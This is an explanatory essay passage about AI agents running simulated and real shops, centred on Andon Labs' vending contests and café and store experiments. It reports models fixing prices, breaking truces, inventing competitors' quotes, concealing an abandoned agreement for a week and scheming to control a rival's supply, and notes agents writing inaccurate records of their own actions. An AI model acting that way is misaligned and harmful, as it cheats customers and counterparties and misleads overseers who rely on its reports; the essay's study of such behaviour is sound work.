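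In July 2026 Andon Labs published the results of a contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. According to an account summarised by Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If every machine charged $2.15, each would sell 100 bottles and earn $65. By charging one cent less, Sol would sell all 300 and earn $192. Sol benefited from the agreement mainly by learning what price to beat.

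According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. It recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements, such as dividing products between competitors. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Opus 5 also abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not disclose this for a week, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

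The language models negotiated in writing, unlike the simple learning programs in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulated market. Their messages make collusion easier to prove, at least until a model learns to avoid written agreements.

The 11 broken truces are harder to judge. Breaking a promise to another model is a bad sign about Opus 5's honesty. But a truce between competitors usually keeps prices up, so Opus 5 would have done customers more harm by keeping all its promises.

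### More capable models and more misconduct

In the vending results, misconduct neither grows nor shrinks steadily as models improve. People who see trading failures as a warning would expect it to grow steadily.

In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 no longer used the deception and supply threats seen in earlier Claude models, though it still fixed prices. A month later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that both behaviors had returned in the newer Fable 5. For instance, it planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supply so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Developers' training choices probably explain these reversals better than capability does, since the models were released close together and the more honest one wasn't the weakest.

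It is also unclear how well misconduct pays. According to Distill Intelligence's summary of the results, GPT-5.5 won without misconduct, while Fable 5 formed cartels and still did poorly. Honesty may not be the reason Opus 4.8 had lower profits. Andon Labs found that at its highest effort setting, the model used about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and so had to compress its memory more than twice as often, which could have hurt its performance. If honest models can earn as much as dishonest ones, competition between owners will put less pressure on developers to tolerate cheating.

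When Anthropic released Opus 5, it said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Andon Labs published its results five days later. The two findings could both be right, because Anthropic used standard audits, while the Arena rewarded only money and made the model compete with rivals. If so, good results in general audits would be a poor guide to how a model behaves under a strong financial target.

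The models may also have known that the suppliers and customers weren't real, and people who lie in a board game don't necessarily lie in business. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that nobody has shown that models separate games from reality as reliably as people do. That is a reason to keep testing, but it doesn't show how these models would treat a real supplier. Repeating the contest with an explicit instruction to obey the law and tell the truth would be an easy way to learn more. If the misconduct stopped, the bare instruction to make money would be largely to blame. If it continued, the owner would have a much harder problem, because telling the models to behave well wouldn't be enough.

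### Shops with real customers

In real shops, the failures so far have mostly been blunders. In the first such shop, Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small vending machine in Anthropic's office. *Project Vend* (Willison, 2025) reproduces part of the model's instructions, which told it to "generate profits" and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the model into discounts.

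A later machine did worse, going bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The model behaved in almost the opposite way to a ruthless profit-maximiser. It had a clear financial target and gave it up because people asked, which suggests that its general training to be helpful outweighed the instruction to make money.

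Andon Labs then gave agents larger businesses to run. By August 2025 it had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 it gave an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, about $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Mona had to make a profit, be friendly and work out the details alone.

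Mona, a Google Gemini agent put in charge of a café, arranged electricity, internet and a permit for outdoor tables, and advertised for staff. But *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about a month Mona had spent more than $16,000 and sold only $5,700 worth of food and drink. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it failed to order bread. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory, because Mona lost track of past orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could read at one time. Some of the spending went on setting up the café, so the first month's figures make the business look worse than it was.

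Another agent, Luna, uses Anthropic's models to run a shop in San Francisco. In August 2026 it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna first had to be reminded of the lateness policy it had written. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), people reviewed the decision and carried it out. A visitor the next month found that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

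Agents running simulated shops formed cartels and used false quotes, while those running real shops forgot to order bread. This comparison can't show whether models behave better when the stakes are real, because the real shops used different models, had people watching, and had no rival AI with which to fix prices. The agents in the real shops were also losing money through such basic mistakes that lying to suppliers would have made little difference.

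### How these agents differ from older trading systems

Mona could hire people, sign up suppliers and apply for permits, while Knight's router could only send orders. The wider range gives an agent more ways to do harm, but most of them are slow. Somebody could have returned the gloves, whereas Knight's losses piled up within minutes. A general-purpose agent that trades in a fast market would have many ways to do harm and could also lose money quickly.

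The older programs had no representation of the rules they broke. Opus 5, however, could name the law that its plan might violate, and the agents in *LIVEMACE* could recite the limit they were about to breach. Knowing a rule was not enough to make these agents follow it, though for different reasons. Better arithmetic or an externally enforced limit would prevent the breaches in *LIVEMACE*, but neither would stop an agent from inventing a competitor's quote in an email, which no exchange checks.

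Older systems also kept accurate logs of what the software had done. Knight's error emails, for example, contained the correct name of the faulty function. A language-model agent writes part of its own record, and in the two fleets that part was often wrong. To apply the tests used on Knight and the flash crash, an investigator would need logs that the agent can't write to, as well as the agent's explanations.

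Finally, many owners can now rent the same model, whereas the hedge funds of August 2007 built their own programs, even if they studied the same data. But copies of one model don't always make the same choice. When Barton and colleagues forced models to trade in recorded situations and repeated each situation three times, two versions of Qwen changed their choice in roughly 90 to 95 percent of situations, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 35 percent. The agents in the second fleet tended towards the same trades partly because they all saw the same list of nine assets. Showing different agents different lists might be an easy way to spread out their trades, and the laboratory plans to experiment with the display.
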